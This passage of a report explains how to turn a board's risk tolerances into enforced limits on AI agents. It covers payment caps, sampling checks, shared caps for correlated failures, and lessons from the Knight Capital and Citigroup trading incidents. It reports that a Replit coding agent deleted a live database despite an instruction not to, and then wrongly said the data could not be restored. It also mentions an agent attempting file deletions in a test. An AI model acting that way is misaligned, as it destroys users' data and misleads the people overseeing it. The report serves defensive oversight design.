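Anyone can test this by renumbering the autonomy scale. If the five levels ran from 3 to 7 instead of 1 to 5, they would carry the same information, but the product of impact and autonomy would rise from 20 to 40 (10 × 4) for the wire-transfer agent and from 25 to 35 (5 × 7) for the drafting agent. The wire-transfer agent would now rank higher, though neither agent has changed. Multiplication makes sense when one number is a probability and the other is an amount, such as a 2% chance of losing $50,000, but neither scale here is a probability or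 an amount.

The product has a reasonable basis, since human review does reduce expected losses, but the size of the reduction depends on the reviewer. The formula applies the same large discount whether the reviewer is careful or inattentive. The scales also overlap, because an impact of 10 already means that no human confirms the action, so oversight counts in both numbers.

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj cap T to keep a long list of harmless tools from distorting the score. With the cap, a read-only indexing agent with 60 tools scores 9.2, well within Tier 3. But they go too far in claiming to prove that the breadth of an agent's tools can never raise its tier. An agent with an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 3 scores 9 before its tools are counted, and forty read-only internal tools would add 8, putting it in Tier 2.

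The evidence for the method comes from a simulation of 17 invented agents, whose impact and autonomy scores the researchers chose themselves. When they made a trade-execution agent fail, the software blocked the six agents downstream of it and left the other ten running, as they had programmed it to do. The simulation shows that the calculations work as designed, but because no real agent did any work in it, it cannot show whether Tier 1 agents cause greater losses than Tier 3 agents.

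### Averaging risk scores

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score individual actions instead of whole agents. A language model, with corrections from people, rates an action between 0 and 1 on several dimensions of risk, such as privacy, consent and reversibility. If a dimension matters in more than one context, its rating is a weighted average over those contexts. The overall score is then the weighted average across the dimensions, multiplied by 100:

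score = 100 × (sum of weight × rating) ÷ (sum of weights)

In the sample bands, the software approves an action that scores below 30, applies extra safeguards between 30 and 60, and refers anything higher to a person.

Averaging avoids the distortions of multiplication but can hide one severe danger among several mild ones. Suppose the payments agent is about to pay a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday. A reviewer might rate the action 1.0 for irreversibility, 0.9 for financial harm, 0.2 for lack of transparency, 0.1 for privacy and 0 for unfairness. With equal weights the score is 44, so the payment would not automatically go to a person, even though a recent change of bank details is one of the clearest signs of invoice fraud. The low privacy and unfairness ratings are correct, but they lower the score without making the company any less likely to lose the money.

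Satta Chiris and Mishra partly anticipate this problem. They also measure how concentrated the risk is, from 0 to 100, and recommend a targeted review when a low average hides a few high ratings. The suspicious payment would score about 84. Users can also write rules that override the average. But a company that used only the three bands would miss the problem.

The choice of weights can make this problem worse. One suggested split gives 50% of the weight to universal dimensions, 40% to industry-specific ones and 10% to action-specific ones. With that split, the worst possible rating on every action-specific dimension adds only 10 points to the score.

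AURA has less evidence behind it than the ExxonMobil method. Satta Chiris and Mishra work through one example, a web agent that is about to submit someone's personal details to an untrusted site. Consent is rated 0.80 and autonomy 0.72, but the overall score is 58, just under the threshold for referring the action to a person. The agent must confirm the email address and verify the user's identity before it continues, which seems fair. They don't report how often the scores match expert judgement or predict harm. They also acknowledge that language models can answer differently when someone rewords a question, and cannot reliably assess risk on their own in most contexts.

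### The company's payments and coding agents

The multiplying formula is the easiest of the three to apply to the invented company, and applying it shows which facts affect the score. The payments agent has four tools that read internal data and one that sends money, so its tool score is 7. The coding agents can read code and write to a draft copy, so their tool score is 3. Permission to release changes to the live ordering system would add 5. The impact scores are a matter of judgement.

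| Agent and arrangement | Impact | Autonomy | Tools | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments agent; a clerk sees only the exceptions | 10 | 4 | 7 | 26.8 | 2 |
| Payments agent; nobody reviews individual payments | 10 | 5 | 7 | 32.8 | 1 |
| Payments agent; a clerk can cancel each payment before a timer runs out | 10 | 2 | 7 | 14.8 | 3 |
| Payments agent; a clerk sees only the exceptions, and the agent can also change bank details | 10 | 4 | 12 | 28.8 | 1 |
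| Coding agent; a programmer approves every change | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Coding agent that can release changes; a programmer sees only the exceptions | 9 | 4 | 8 | 24.8 | 2 |

Versions of the same payments agent fall into all three tiers. The cancel button has the largest effect, moving the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3, though a clerk with 29 seconds per invoice could hardly use it. Small judgements can also change the tier. The agent that can change bank details is in Tier 1 only if the company classes such a change as irreversible. If the company accepts that a clerk can always change the details back, the score drops to 27.8 and the agent moves to Tier 2. A manager could also move the fully autonomous version into Tier 2 by rating its impact as 8 instead of 10, so the chief risk officer has good reason to check the ratings.

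Some important facts have no effect on the score. The formula counts the tools an agent has, not how often it uses them, so the payments agent scores the same when the number of invoices doubles at year-end. It also scores each of the 40 coding agents separately, so they can all be placed in the low-risk Tier 3 even though one faulty instruction could make them fail together.

The company would do better with a simpler rule that puts an agent in the top tier if it could cause irreversible harm beyond any of the board's tolerances before someone is likely to stop it, whatever its other scores. The potential harm from agents that share a model or instructions is added together. The payments agent sends about $500,000 an hour, so an hour of payments to the wrong accounts would use up the whole event tolerance. It is therefore in the top tier under every arrangement in the table. It would move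 to a lower tier only if people properly checked each payment before it went out, or if software capped the total it could send.

The coding agents would be in the top tier if they could release changes, because a bad release could stop customers from ordering for more than four hours. If a programmer has to approve every change, the agents probably belong in the middle tier. The lowest tier would be too lenient, since one programmer may approve similar changes from many agents and miss the same fault each time.

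This rule still relies on judgement, especially about how quickly someone would notice a problem. It may also put so many agents in the top tier that the tier loses its purpose. The company's best response would be to reduce those agents' access. If only three of the 40 coding agents need to release changes, removing that permission from the other 37 would move them down a tier and leave the testers with three to examine closely.

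## Calculating numerical limits

The tiers show which of the invented company's agents deserve the most scrutiny, but they don't set how much money the payments agent may send in an hour. Someone has to convert the board's tolerances into limits on particular agents and actions. Banks have long done this for their trading desks, and much of the arithmetic also applies to agents.

### From the board to the trading desk

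Patricia Jackson, a risk adviser at the accounting firm EY, gives an example in the World Economic Forum's *Why bank boards should set risk appetites* (2014). A bank could lose up to £20 billion in an extreme crisis and remain viable, but its board decides to accept losses of no more than £10 billion. The bank then divides the £10 billion among its legal entities, business lines and types of risk. The head of each business line has to keep both actual losses and possible future losses within that line's share.

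The shares can add up to more than £10 billion if the bank expects its businesses to lose money at different times. Jackson notes that the bank must decide how much to allow for this. A generous allowance is risky because losses that look unrelated in ordinary years can occur together in a crisis, when the board needs the £10 billion limit to hold.

Boards usually approve the resulting limits. For *Concentration Limit Frameworks* (2024), IACPM, an association of credit portfolio managers, surveyed 49 banks and three insurers. Boards at these firms most often reviewed and approved limits when they set risk appetite, then passed them to the business lines and the risk function.

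The investment bank Lehman Brothers, which failed in September 2008, based its firm-wide risk limit on what it could comfortably afford to lose. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), by the court-appointed examiner of its bankruptcy, describes the calculation. Lehman's finance department projected the firm's revenue and subtracted the income it expected to lose in a downturn. It then worked out how much more the firm could lose while still paying staff adequately and giving investors a minimally acceptable return. Risk managers divided that amount among business lines and regions according to their expected returns, client demand for products, and planned changes in the business. The limit was much less exact than it looked, because most of these inputs were judgements and Lehman's written policy did not specify a method.

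A trader cannot apply a share of a possible loss directly to a trade, so risk managers convert it into an exposure, which is how much the desk would lose if a price moved by a given amount. Suppose a corporate bond desk may lose £50 million, and the bank wants it to withstand a rise of one percentage point (100 basis points) in the interest rates on its bonds. The desk may then hold bonds that would lose at most £500,000 per basis point. It can calculate this exposure every morning, before it has lost anything. The BIS, an organisation of central banks that publishes international banking standards, calls for desk limits based on a suitable measure of market risk or on the total size of the desk's positions. It also says banks must produce daily reports on exposures and breaches, and reports on how much of each intraday limit a desk has used.

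The FSB says limits should be measurable, forward-looking, specific, suited to the portfolio a firm actually holds, and not overly complicated, ambiguous or subjective. "The payments agent may send at most $125,000 in any 60 minutes" meets these conditions. A rule that the agent "must take particular care with large payments" would be too subjective, because two managers could disagree about whether the agent had complied. A monthly cap on losses already suffered would be measurable but not forward-looking, since the company would learn of a breach only after losing the money. The FSB also tells firms to weigh the benefit of more limits against the cost of monitoring them.

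### Dividing the $2 million

The payments agent pays about 250,000 invoices a year, worth $1 billion. If 0.1% of that money, or $1 million, goes to the wrong place and the company recovers 80% of it, the final cost is $200,000. The finance director can budget for $200,000, but the board's statement measures losses before recoveries, so the full $1 million counts against the yearly tolerance of $2 million.

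The company also has to allow for one bad event, which could cost up to $500,000. This brings the payments agent's total to $1.5 million and leaves $500,000 for the 40 coding agents and everything else. Dividing the remainder equally among the coding agents would give each one $12,500, a poor limit because a single bad release could cost far more. The company would do better to give the whole remainder to the manager of the coding team.

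This division makes the estimated 0.1% error rate a limit. At 0.15%, ordinary errors would cost $1.5 million, and one bad event would bring losses from the payments agent alone to $2 million.

An agent with a true error rate of exactly 0.1% would still be a bad choice, because it would exceed its $1 million limit in roughly half of all years. It would average 250 errors a year, but the number would usually vary by chance between about 220 and 280. An agent with a true rate of 0.08% would average 200 errors and would rarely make more than 250. In practice, invoices differ in size, so the yearly cost would vary more than the number of errors, and the company would need a larger margin.

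### How much the agent may pay in an hour

At full speed, the agent pays 125 invoices an hour, and an hour of wholly wrong payments would use up the $500,000 event tolerance. How much the company loses therefore depends on the stop time, which runs from the agent's first harmful action to the moment someone or something halts it. To keep the worst case within the tolerance, the company can set:

hourly cap = event tolerance ÷ stop time in hours

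Suppose clerks compare the agent's payments with supplier records only at midday and at the close of business. An error that starts first thing in the morning could then continue for four hours, so the hourly cap must be $500,000 ÷ 4 = $125,000, or about 31 average invoices.

| Stop time | Hourly cap | Average invoices an hour | Share of the normal workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $1,000,000 | 250 | All of it, even when invoices double at year-end |
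| 1 hour | $500,000 | 125 | All of it |
| 4 hours | $125,000 | 31 | A quarter |
| 8 hours | $62,500 | 15 | An eighth |

With a four-hour stop time, people would have to pay three quarters of the invoices by hand. The company would probably prefer to pay someone to check the agent's work every hour. A faster off switch would make little difference, because nearly all of the four hours passes before anyone notices the problem.

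The cap should be in dollars rather than a number of invoices, since 31 invoices of $20,000 each would come to $620,000. A dollar cap also means that a person has to handle any invoice above $125,000. The cap should apply to any 60-minute period rather than to each clock hour. Otherwise, an agent that went wrong at 10:59 could spend the 10 o'clock allowance in a minute, then the allowances for 11, 12, 1 and 2 o'clock before someone stopped it at 2:59. It would lose $625,000 in four hours without breaching the cap.

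The company could instead cap the total value of unchecked payments, which would avoid relying on an estimated stop time. If the cap were $500,000, the agent would have to pause on reaching it until a clerk had checked some of the payments. This is the safer limit if the clerks are good at finding errors, though it makes the agent's output depend on their working hours.

Both caps suit a sudden failure in which every payment is wrong, which is also the kind that people notice soonest. A fault that affects only a few payments can last much longer. The more general formula is:

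loss = money paid per hour × share of it that is wrong × stop time in hours

If a fault would show up only in the suppliers' monthly statements, the stop time is about 160 working hours. An agent working at full speed would pay out $80 million in that time. A fault affecting just over 0.6% of that money, or about six average invoices a day out of 1,000, would cost $500,000.

Lower limits on the riskiest payments would help with such faults. Banks set sub-limits for higher-risk exposures and emerging risks, according to IACPM's *Concentration Limit Frameworks and Linkages to Risk Appetite* (2024). The company could similarly cap total payments to suppliers whose bank details changed in the past 30 days at $10,000 an hour. A fraud that went unnoticed for two eight-hour working days could then take at most $160,000 through those accounts.

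### How many payments to check

The company also has to find out whether the agent's error rate is below 0.1%. Suppose staff check n payments and find no errors. If each payment independently has a probability p of being wrong, the probability of n correct payments in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants an agent with an error rate of 0.1% to have no more than a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, so it needs:

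0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 checked payments without an error are therefore enough, which is three days' work for the agent. For small error rates, the number needed is always close to 3 divided by the rate, which statisticians call the rule of three.

95% confidence here means that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% or worse would pass at most one time in 20. The chance that a passing agent is good enough may not be 95%, because it also depends on how good such agents usually are.

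Good agents will often fail this test. An agent with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of processing 3,000 payments without an error. A company that wants to allow one error should plan from the start to check about 4,750 payments. If it instead keeps extending the test whenever an agent fails, a bad agent gets extra chances to pass.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for software. Suppose the 3,000 invoices come in 60 formats, and the agent reads each format either always correctly or always wrongly. Checking 50 invoices in one format then reveals no more than checking one, so the company has in effect done only 60 tests. By the rule of three, it can conclude only that the agent probably misreads fewer than 5% of formats. The company should therefore choose payments at random from many weeks, suppliers and invoice sizes,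 and test again when someone changes the model or its instructions.

The test also counts invoices, whereas the limit applies to money. If the agent gets 0.05% of invoices wrong but those invoices are ten times the average size, the errors affect 0.5% of the money. Checking a larger share of the big invoices would help the company find out whether errors are concentrated there.

Sampling does little to rule out very rare failures. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one payment in a million triggers a disaster, staff would have to check three million payments, or 12 years of the agent's work. For these failures, the company has to rely on caps that limit the damage.

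### Ten agents with the same fault

Suppose the company grows until it needs ten such payments agents, all using one model. A bad model update could make all of them pay the wrong accounts, and at full speed they would lose $5 million an hour. Capping each agent at $125,000 an hour would still let each one lose $500,000 over a four-hour stop time. Together, the ten could lose $5 million, which is ten times what the board accepts from one event.

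The ten agents therefore need a shared cap of $125,000 an hour. Dividing it equally would give each agent $12,500, or about three invoices, and would leave the share of any agent with nothing to pay unused. A common pool is better, though the software that applies the cap then has to add up all ten agents' payments as they happen. The company could let all ten agents work at full speed only if it could stop them within six minutes.

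Besides a model, agents may share instructions, a supplier database or a login, so one agent can belong to several groups, each with its own cap. Moving five of the agents to another company's model would protect them from a bad update to the first model, but not from a wrong account number in the database.

A total is also misleading if it omits the riskiest items. Valukas's testimony to Congress, *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (2010), describes how Lehman tested how much it could lose in a crisis but left out many of its riskiest assets, including commercial real estate. The tests it shared with its regulator always showed losses of less than $4 billion. When Lehman tried including the missing assets in 2008, one test showed a loss of $9.4 billion and another $13.4 billion. A company could make the same mistake by leaving the agents inside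 purchased software out of its total.

### The average of the worst years

Average losses do not show how dangerous a shared fault is. Suppose each of the ten agents has a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs $500,000. The expected total loss is $50,000 a year, whether the agents fail independently or all at once. But a year with any failures usually costs $500,000 if the agents fail independently, and $5 million if they all fail at once.

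Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of years. Suppose a company simulates 100 equally likely years and loses $1 million in 94 of them, $2 million in five and $12 million in one. In the worst five years, it loses $12 million once and $2 million four times, so the 95% expected shortfall is $20 million ÷ 5 = $4 million.

Value-at-risk, the older measure, gives only the loss where the worst cases begin, here $2 million. It would still be $2 million if the worst year cost $52 million, whereas the expected shortfall would rise to $12 million. A board that looked only at value-at-risk would think the company was just within its tolerance in both cases.

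For the ten agents, the average loss in the worst 1% of years is about $720,000 if they fail independently, but $5 million if they always fail together. A company that assumed independence when its agents always fail together would underestimate this loss by a factor of about seven, even if it had the right failure rate for every agent.

### Risk appetite as a set of acceptable risks

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use expected shortfall to turn the risk appetite statement into a mathematical object. Both work at the Federal Reserve, though they write in a personal capacity. In their version, each kind of harm has a maximum expected shortfall, which the department responsible for it sets: the finance department for money lost, for example, and the head of information security for data exposed. The board, the legal department or a regulator sets a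 maximum probability for an irreversible catastrophe. The risk is acceptable if:

expected shortfall of harm k ≤ limit for harm k, for every kind of harm

probability of an irreversible catastrophe ≤ ε

The "acceptance set" contains every risk that meets all these conditions, and Nagaraj and Lee identify it with the risk appetite statement. The set is made up of probability distributions rather than single outcomes, so a company that gambled recklessly and got through the year without a loss would still have taken an unacceptable risk. Management then has to find combinations of safeguards that bring the risk inside the set, and choose the cheapest.

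They prove that, under their assumptions, review and reversibility cannot always keep losses within a company's limit, however much it spends on them. In their example, an agent that deals with customers might make an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000. In the worst scenario they allow, this happens in about 0.59% of customer sessions. These sessions make up more than half of the worst 1%, so the average loss across that 1% is at least about $29,700. The example's limit on this average is $2,500, so the company has to make most such transfers impossible, for instance by removing the agent's permission to send them.

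The proof assumes that a reviewer can never stop the irreversible action. This is sometimes true, but a clerk who has to approve a payment before it leaves the bank can stop it. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result weakens if review sometimes works. In their example, a reviewer would have to stop about 92% of the transfers to bring the $29,700 down to $2,500. However, many of the simulated transfers are larger than $50,000, and the simulated expected shortfall is about $148,000, so the reviewer would have to stop at least 98%. That would be hard for someone who approves transfers all day, so prevention is still the better choice in this example, even though the proof does not show that every company needs it.

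Nagaraj and Lee also prove that adding agents does not remove the risk from a shared fault. They model each agent's harm as the sum of an independent part and a common shock that hits every agent. In one example, the independent part averages 0.15 units of harm and a shock of 1 unit occurs 3% of the time, so the average harm per agent is 0.18. With thousands of agents, the independent errors average out, but the shock still occurs in three fifths of the worst 5% of cases. The expected shortfall therefore stays near 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75 per agent, however many more agents the company adds.

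This result depends on the common shock existing. The proof does not show how often agents that share a model fail together, and Nagaraj and Lee chose all their numbers for illustration. They call estimating such numbers from real deployments the central unsolved problem. The result is good evidence that a company should not assume its agents' errors will cancel out, but the company cannot use it to work out how large a common cap should be.

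Using different models may not remove the common risk either. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents with no shared model can still suffer losses together if they respond to one another's behaviour, and respond more strongly under stress. They propose experiments to measure whether real agents do this.

Their simulation also shows why multiplying averages can be misleading. They multiplied the average probability of a harmful action, its average severity and its average reach to estimate an agent's average financial loss per session, and got $838. The true average in the simulation was $1,775, because an attack raised all three at once. The invented company's figure of $200,000 in unrecovered losses has the same weakness. The company may recover 80% of the money from honest suppliers who receive a duplicate payment, but a fraudster will choose a large invoice and quickly move the money where the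 company can't recover it.

A limit on probability also needs to be checked against the volume of work. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a tolerance of one catastrophe per 1,000 sessions would permit 1,000 catastrophes a year in a business with a million sessions. For the payments agent, the same tolerance would permit 250 a year. A board should ask for the expected number of events in a year along with the probability of each.

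### Harms without a price

Some of the board's tolerances are not in dollars. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible way to put a dollar value on an exposed customer record, and that choosing a value hides a judgement about what matters inside a constant. The company can instead limit the harm in its own units, such as the number of records exposed. It then can't use spare room under the dollar tolerance to justify exposing more records unless the board explicitly allows that trade.

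The board accepts the exposure of at most 200 customers' records in a year. Suppose an agent that answers customers' questions opens one record for each customer, and the company could stop it within four hours of a leak. The stop-time formula then limits the agent to 200 ÷ 4 = 50 records an hour. But leaks often go unnoticed for weeks, and the hourly limit would then be far too high. A limit on the total number of records the agent can access would be safer.

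The coding agents need such a limit if they test their changes on real customer data. If each of the 40 agents had its own sample of 50 customers, a fault they all shared could expose 2,000 people. Using the same sample for every agent would reduce that to 50, because the tolerance counts customers rather than copies of their data. The company could then have four leaks in a year, each with a different sample, without exceeding its tolerance. Realistic but invented customer data would be better still, since a leak would expose nobody.

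The company can base its limit on deleted records on how long it takes to restore them. Suppose the coding agents can delete product records that the ordering system needs, and engineers can restore 50,000 records an hour from a backup. The board allows ordering to be unavailable for at most four hours. If stopping the agents takes one hour, three hours remain to restore the records, so together the agents may delete at most 150,000 records before someone checks the deletions. This limit works only if the backup is complete. If the company makes backups once a night, it could permanently lose a whole day's changes even if the agents delete few records, so it also needs a limit on the time between backups.

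For other harms, such as misleading letters to customers, someone has to judge whether they have occurred. A compliance officer could read 300 randomly chosen letters a month and grade each as accurate, unclear or seriously misleading, with a limit of zero seriously misleading letters. If the officer found none in a month, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the agent's letters were seriously misleading, if errors were independent. The officer should work from written examples of each grade, so that a colleague would grade the same letters similarly.

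The board will also want to know what a stricter limit would cost. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each extra unit of a safeguard removes the same fraction of the remaining harm, so every halving of the harm costs the same amount. If cutting the expected shortfall from 400 exposed records to 200 took two more reviewers, cutting it from 200 to 100 would take another two, for half as large a reduction. Reviewers may not follow this pattern in practice, but management could measure what the first two achieve before asking the board to pay for more.

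## Enforcing limits before an agent acts

The invented company has an hourly cap of $125,000 for its payments agent, based on a stop time of four hours. It could write the cap into the payments department's policy, the agent's instructions, or the software that sends the money. Only the software can reliably stop a payment that would exceed the cap.

A policy depends on people to enforce it. The payments manager may notice at the end of the day that the agent paid $180,000 between 10 and 11 o'clock, but by then the money has gone. An instruction can influence the agent before it pays, because the model receives the instruction each time it chooses a step. But the model also receives invoices, emails and the results of earlier steps, so the instruction makes an excessive payment less likely but still possible. Reid and colleagues note that language models tend to lose track of a task as their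 input grows longer. The agent may also add up its earlier payments wrongly.

A hard limit is enforced by a program separate from the agent. Suppose the cap is $125,000 in any 60-minute period, and an agent that has paid $110,000 in the past 60 minutes requests a payment of $20,000. The program adds the two amounts, finds that the total exceeds the cap, and refuses the payment. It does this however the model interpreted its instructions, as long as the agent can't change the program, the cap or the record of payments.

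Instructions are still useful, because an agent that has been told the cap can leave large invoices for a clerk instead of requesting payments that the software will block. Instructions can also cover rules that can't become hard limits. For example, no simple program can tell whether a letter to a customer is misleading.

In its June draft, the FSB suggested that firms adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final guidance, it dropped this advice and told firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans", according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The change seems right for limits. A manager can usually expect an employee who knows a spending limit to ask before exceeding it, but has much less reason to expect this of an agent.

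In a well-known incident in July 2025, a coding agent sold by the company Replit deleted a live database holding records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no further changes. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate customers' development databases from their live ones. Only Lemkin's instruction had protected the live data, though one incident doesn't show how often agents ignore instructions.

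An agent tried to delete data files during the life insurer's test in the FSB's final report, which DIGIT describes. Such an attempt does no damage if the agent's login does not allow deletions.

### What the trading rules require

Automated trading is the closest financial precedent, because trading programs, like AI agents, act faster than people can check and make mistakes that are expensive to undo. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or for themselves.

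A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to prevent orders that would take the broker or a customer over a pre-set credit or capital threshold. They must also prevent orders that appear to be duplicates or that exceed set limits on price or size, singly or over a short period. Reporting an excessive order to managers after the trade would not be enough. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

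The European Union's standards for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, have applied since January 2018 and are more specific. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send to an exchange. After a set number of repeated executions, a throttle must turn off the trading system until a designated employee turns it back on. Firms must test their algorithms away from the live system, and their monitoring must generate alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. They also need a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange.

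Regulators are also starting to ask for limits on AI agents. In November 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). Companies that write such limits can learn from two trading firms that had limits but did not enforce the most important ones.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

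Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. In late July 2012 it set out to install new code on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused a setting that had once activated it. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that signalled to the old code that an order was complete, and had not retested the code, so the old code would keep sending orders indefinitely if something activated it.

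At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system began emailing staff about an error. It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, the old code processed 212 customer orders and sent millions of its own. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and a $3.15 billion short position (shares it had sold but did not own) in others. It lost more than $460 million.

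The unwanted positions built up in a Knight account with a limit of $2 million. They grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so the account probably passed its limit in about a second. But no software used the limit to block orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their screen didn't show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight could have built an automatic stop, because it already had one for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

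A block at $2 million might have interrupted legitimate trading, because the account held positions from several sources. The position could also have kept growing after the block, because Knight's position limits did not count orders Knight had sent but the market had not yet filled. A payments agent can exceed its cap in the same way if the cap omits payments still waiting to leave the bank.

The system kept trading while the technology team looked for the cause, which took up most of the stop time. The team then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The best guidance would have let staff disconnect it when they saw a symptom, such as a position far above its limit, before they knew the cause. Similarly,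 a clerk who sees the payments agent paying unfamiliar accounts should be able to halt it without first proving that the agent is at fault.

Knight had been subject to the market access rule for more than a year. It agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying most of the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

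Citigroup had more working controls than Knight. On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at its London broker meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. At 8:54 the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for their value, which created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader checked the size in a field that had lost its price data and was using a default price of minus one. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the field therefore showed minus 58 million, close enough to the number the trader expected.

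At 8:56 a pop-up displayed 711 messages, but only 18 were visible without scrolling. Of the 711, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The rest were soft blocks, which are warnings that the trader could override without reading them all, and the trader did so.

| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hard limits on individual stocks, including one of $2 billion | 65 hard blocks |
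| Warning for baskets above $100 million | The software could not calculate the basket's value, and the trader could override the warning |
| Alerts for orders above $25 million entering the trading algorithm | 284 alerts, which did not stop the orders and which nobody escalated |
| Automatic suspensions inside the algorithm | 242 orders suspended, worth $163 billion |
| Hard limit on the value of the whole basket | The London desk had none |

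According to the FCA, the hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the basket and the remaining $189 billion went to the algorithm. The PRA puts the second figure at $196 billion. At 9:07 the trader looked at another risk screen for a different reason and saw a large, growing position that should not have been there. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and several European indices had fallen while it was selling.

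A hard limit on the basket's total value would have blocked the whole order, and Citigroup's New York desk had used one for about nine years. The PRA found that a hard limit on the size of each order, relative to the stock's average daily trading volume, could also have prevented the incident. The $2 billion limit on each stock was far too high to prevent it, because the intended basket averaged about $166,000 a stock and even the mistaken one averaged less than $1.3 billion. Citigroup later lowered the limit to $250 million, but 349 orders just under that amount would still add up to $87 billion. For the same reason, a company that caps each payment also needs to cap the total.

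The warning for baskets above $100 million failed more subtly. When the software lacked the price data to value the basket, it added a message about this to the bottom of the list and let the trader continue. The software should have treated an unknown value as a breach. If the invented company's software can't add up the agent's recent payments because the database is down, it should block new payments until the database is back, even though some suppliers will wait longer to be paid.

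The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, so in 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of what it had received. If it had tried to sell everything at once, the trader's quick discovery would have helped much less. Neither of the teams responsible for monitoring trades in real time alerted the trader.

Hard limits also depend on who can change them. Over 14 months, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made 985 changes to one maximum order value without the approval that the bank's policy required. An agent has no hard limit if it can edit its own cap, and almost none if its manager can raise the cap without anyone else's approval.

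The two British regulators fined the firm about £62 million in total. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator.

### Narrow credentials

The simplest way to stop an agent from doing something is to give it a login without permission to do so. The FSB recommends "least privilege" for agents and for any agents they direct, which means giving each one only the permissions its task requires. The payments agent might be able to pay existing suppliers but not to add suppliers or change their bank details. This restriction works whether the agent has misread an invoice, received a bad instruction, or been deceived by a fraudster's email.

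The company can go further by withholding the bank login from the agent. The agent would send its requests to a small payment program, which would hold the login, apply the caps and accept only a few kinds of request. Engineers can test this program far more thoroughly than they can test the agent. The FSB also suggests requiring a person to execute payments that an agent has prepared, which is safer but leaves staff with much of the work.

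Narrow credentials take time to set up, because someone has to find out which permissions each agent needs. The agent will also fail at jobs that nobody anticipated. Engineers then tend to grant broad access to avoid interruptions, and rarely remove it later. Some systems also offer only full access or none. The FSB mentions software that grants or withdraws permissions according to the circumstances, so an agent could have a permission only while it needs it. It also suggests giving each agent its own identifier. If 40 coding agents share one login, the company cannot easily tell which agent made a change, or cut off one without stopping the other 39.

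Restricting an agent's credentials can't prevent harm from actions the agent has to be able to take. For example, an agent that is allowed to pay any existing supplier can still pay the wrong one.

### Spending and rate caps

Caps limit the damage from permitted actions. A spending cap limits the total value of the agent's payments, and a rate cap limits the number of actions in a given time. A check for duplicates, like the one in the American market access rule, could block a second payment to the same supplier for the same invoice number. The company could also copy the European throttle. If a coding agent made the same change 20 times, the company would halt it until an engineer had looked at it.

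When several agents share a spending cap, the software has to reserve the money for one payment before it checks the next request, and release it if the payment fails. Suppose $20,000 of the cap remains, and two agents each request a payment of $15,000 at the same moment. If the software checks both requests before recording either payment, it will approve both, and the agents will exceed the cap by $10,000.

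The main drawback of a cap is that legitimate work stops when the agent reaches it. The $125,000 cap, for instance, leaves three quarters of the invoices to clerks. A cap high enough never to interrupt anyone would probably be too high to protect the company, as Citigroup's limit on individual stocks was.

A limit can also cause a loss when it lets only one of two linked actions through. In May 2018, Citigroup's London broker had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase and resubmitted it in two parts, one of which, for 2 million shares, arrived before the market closed. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price. The price fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

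If an agent cancels a customer's order and a cap then blocks the refund, the customer could lose both the goods and the money. The software should check that the refund can go ahead before it lets the agent cancel the order.

### Separate test and live systems

When coding agents work on a copy of the system, many of their mistakes need not affect anyone outside the team. Separating the copy from the live system would have protected Lemkin's live database from Replit's agent, even though the agent ignored the instruction. At the invented company, a faulty change can break the test version of the ordering system while customers carry on ordering.

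The company has to pay for a second system and keep it similar enough to the live one for the tests to be useful. It also needs realistic test data, preferably without real customers' information. Releases will be slower because someone has to approve each move from the test system to the live one.

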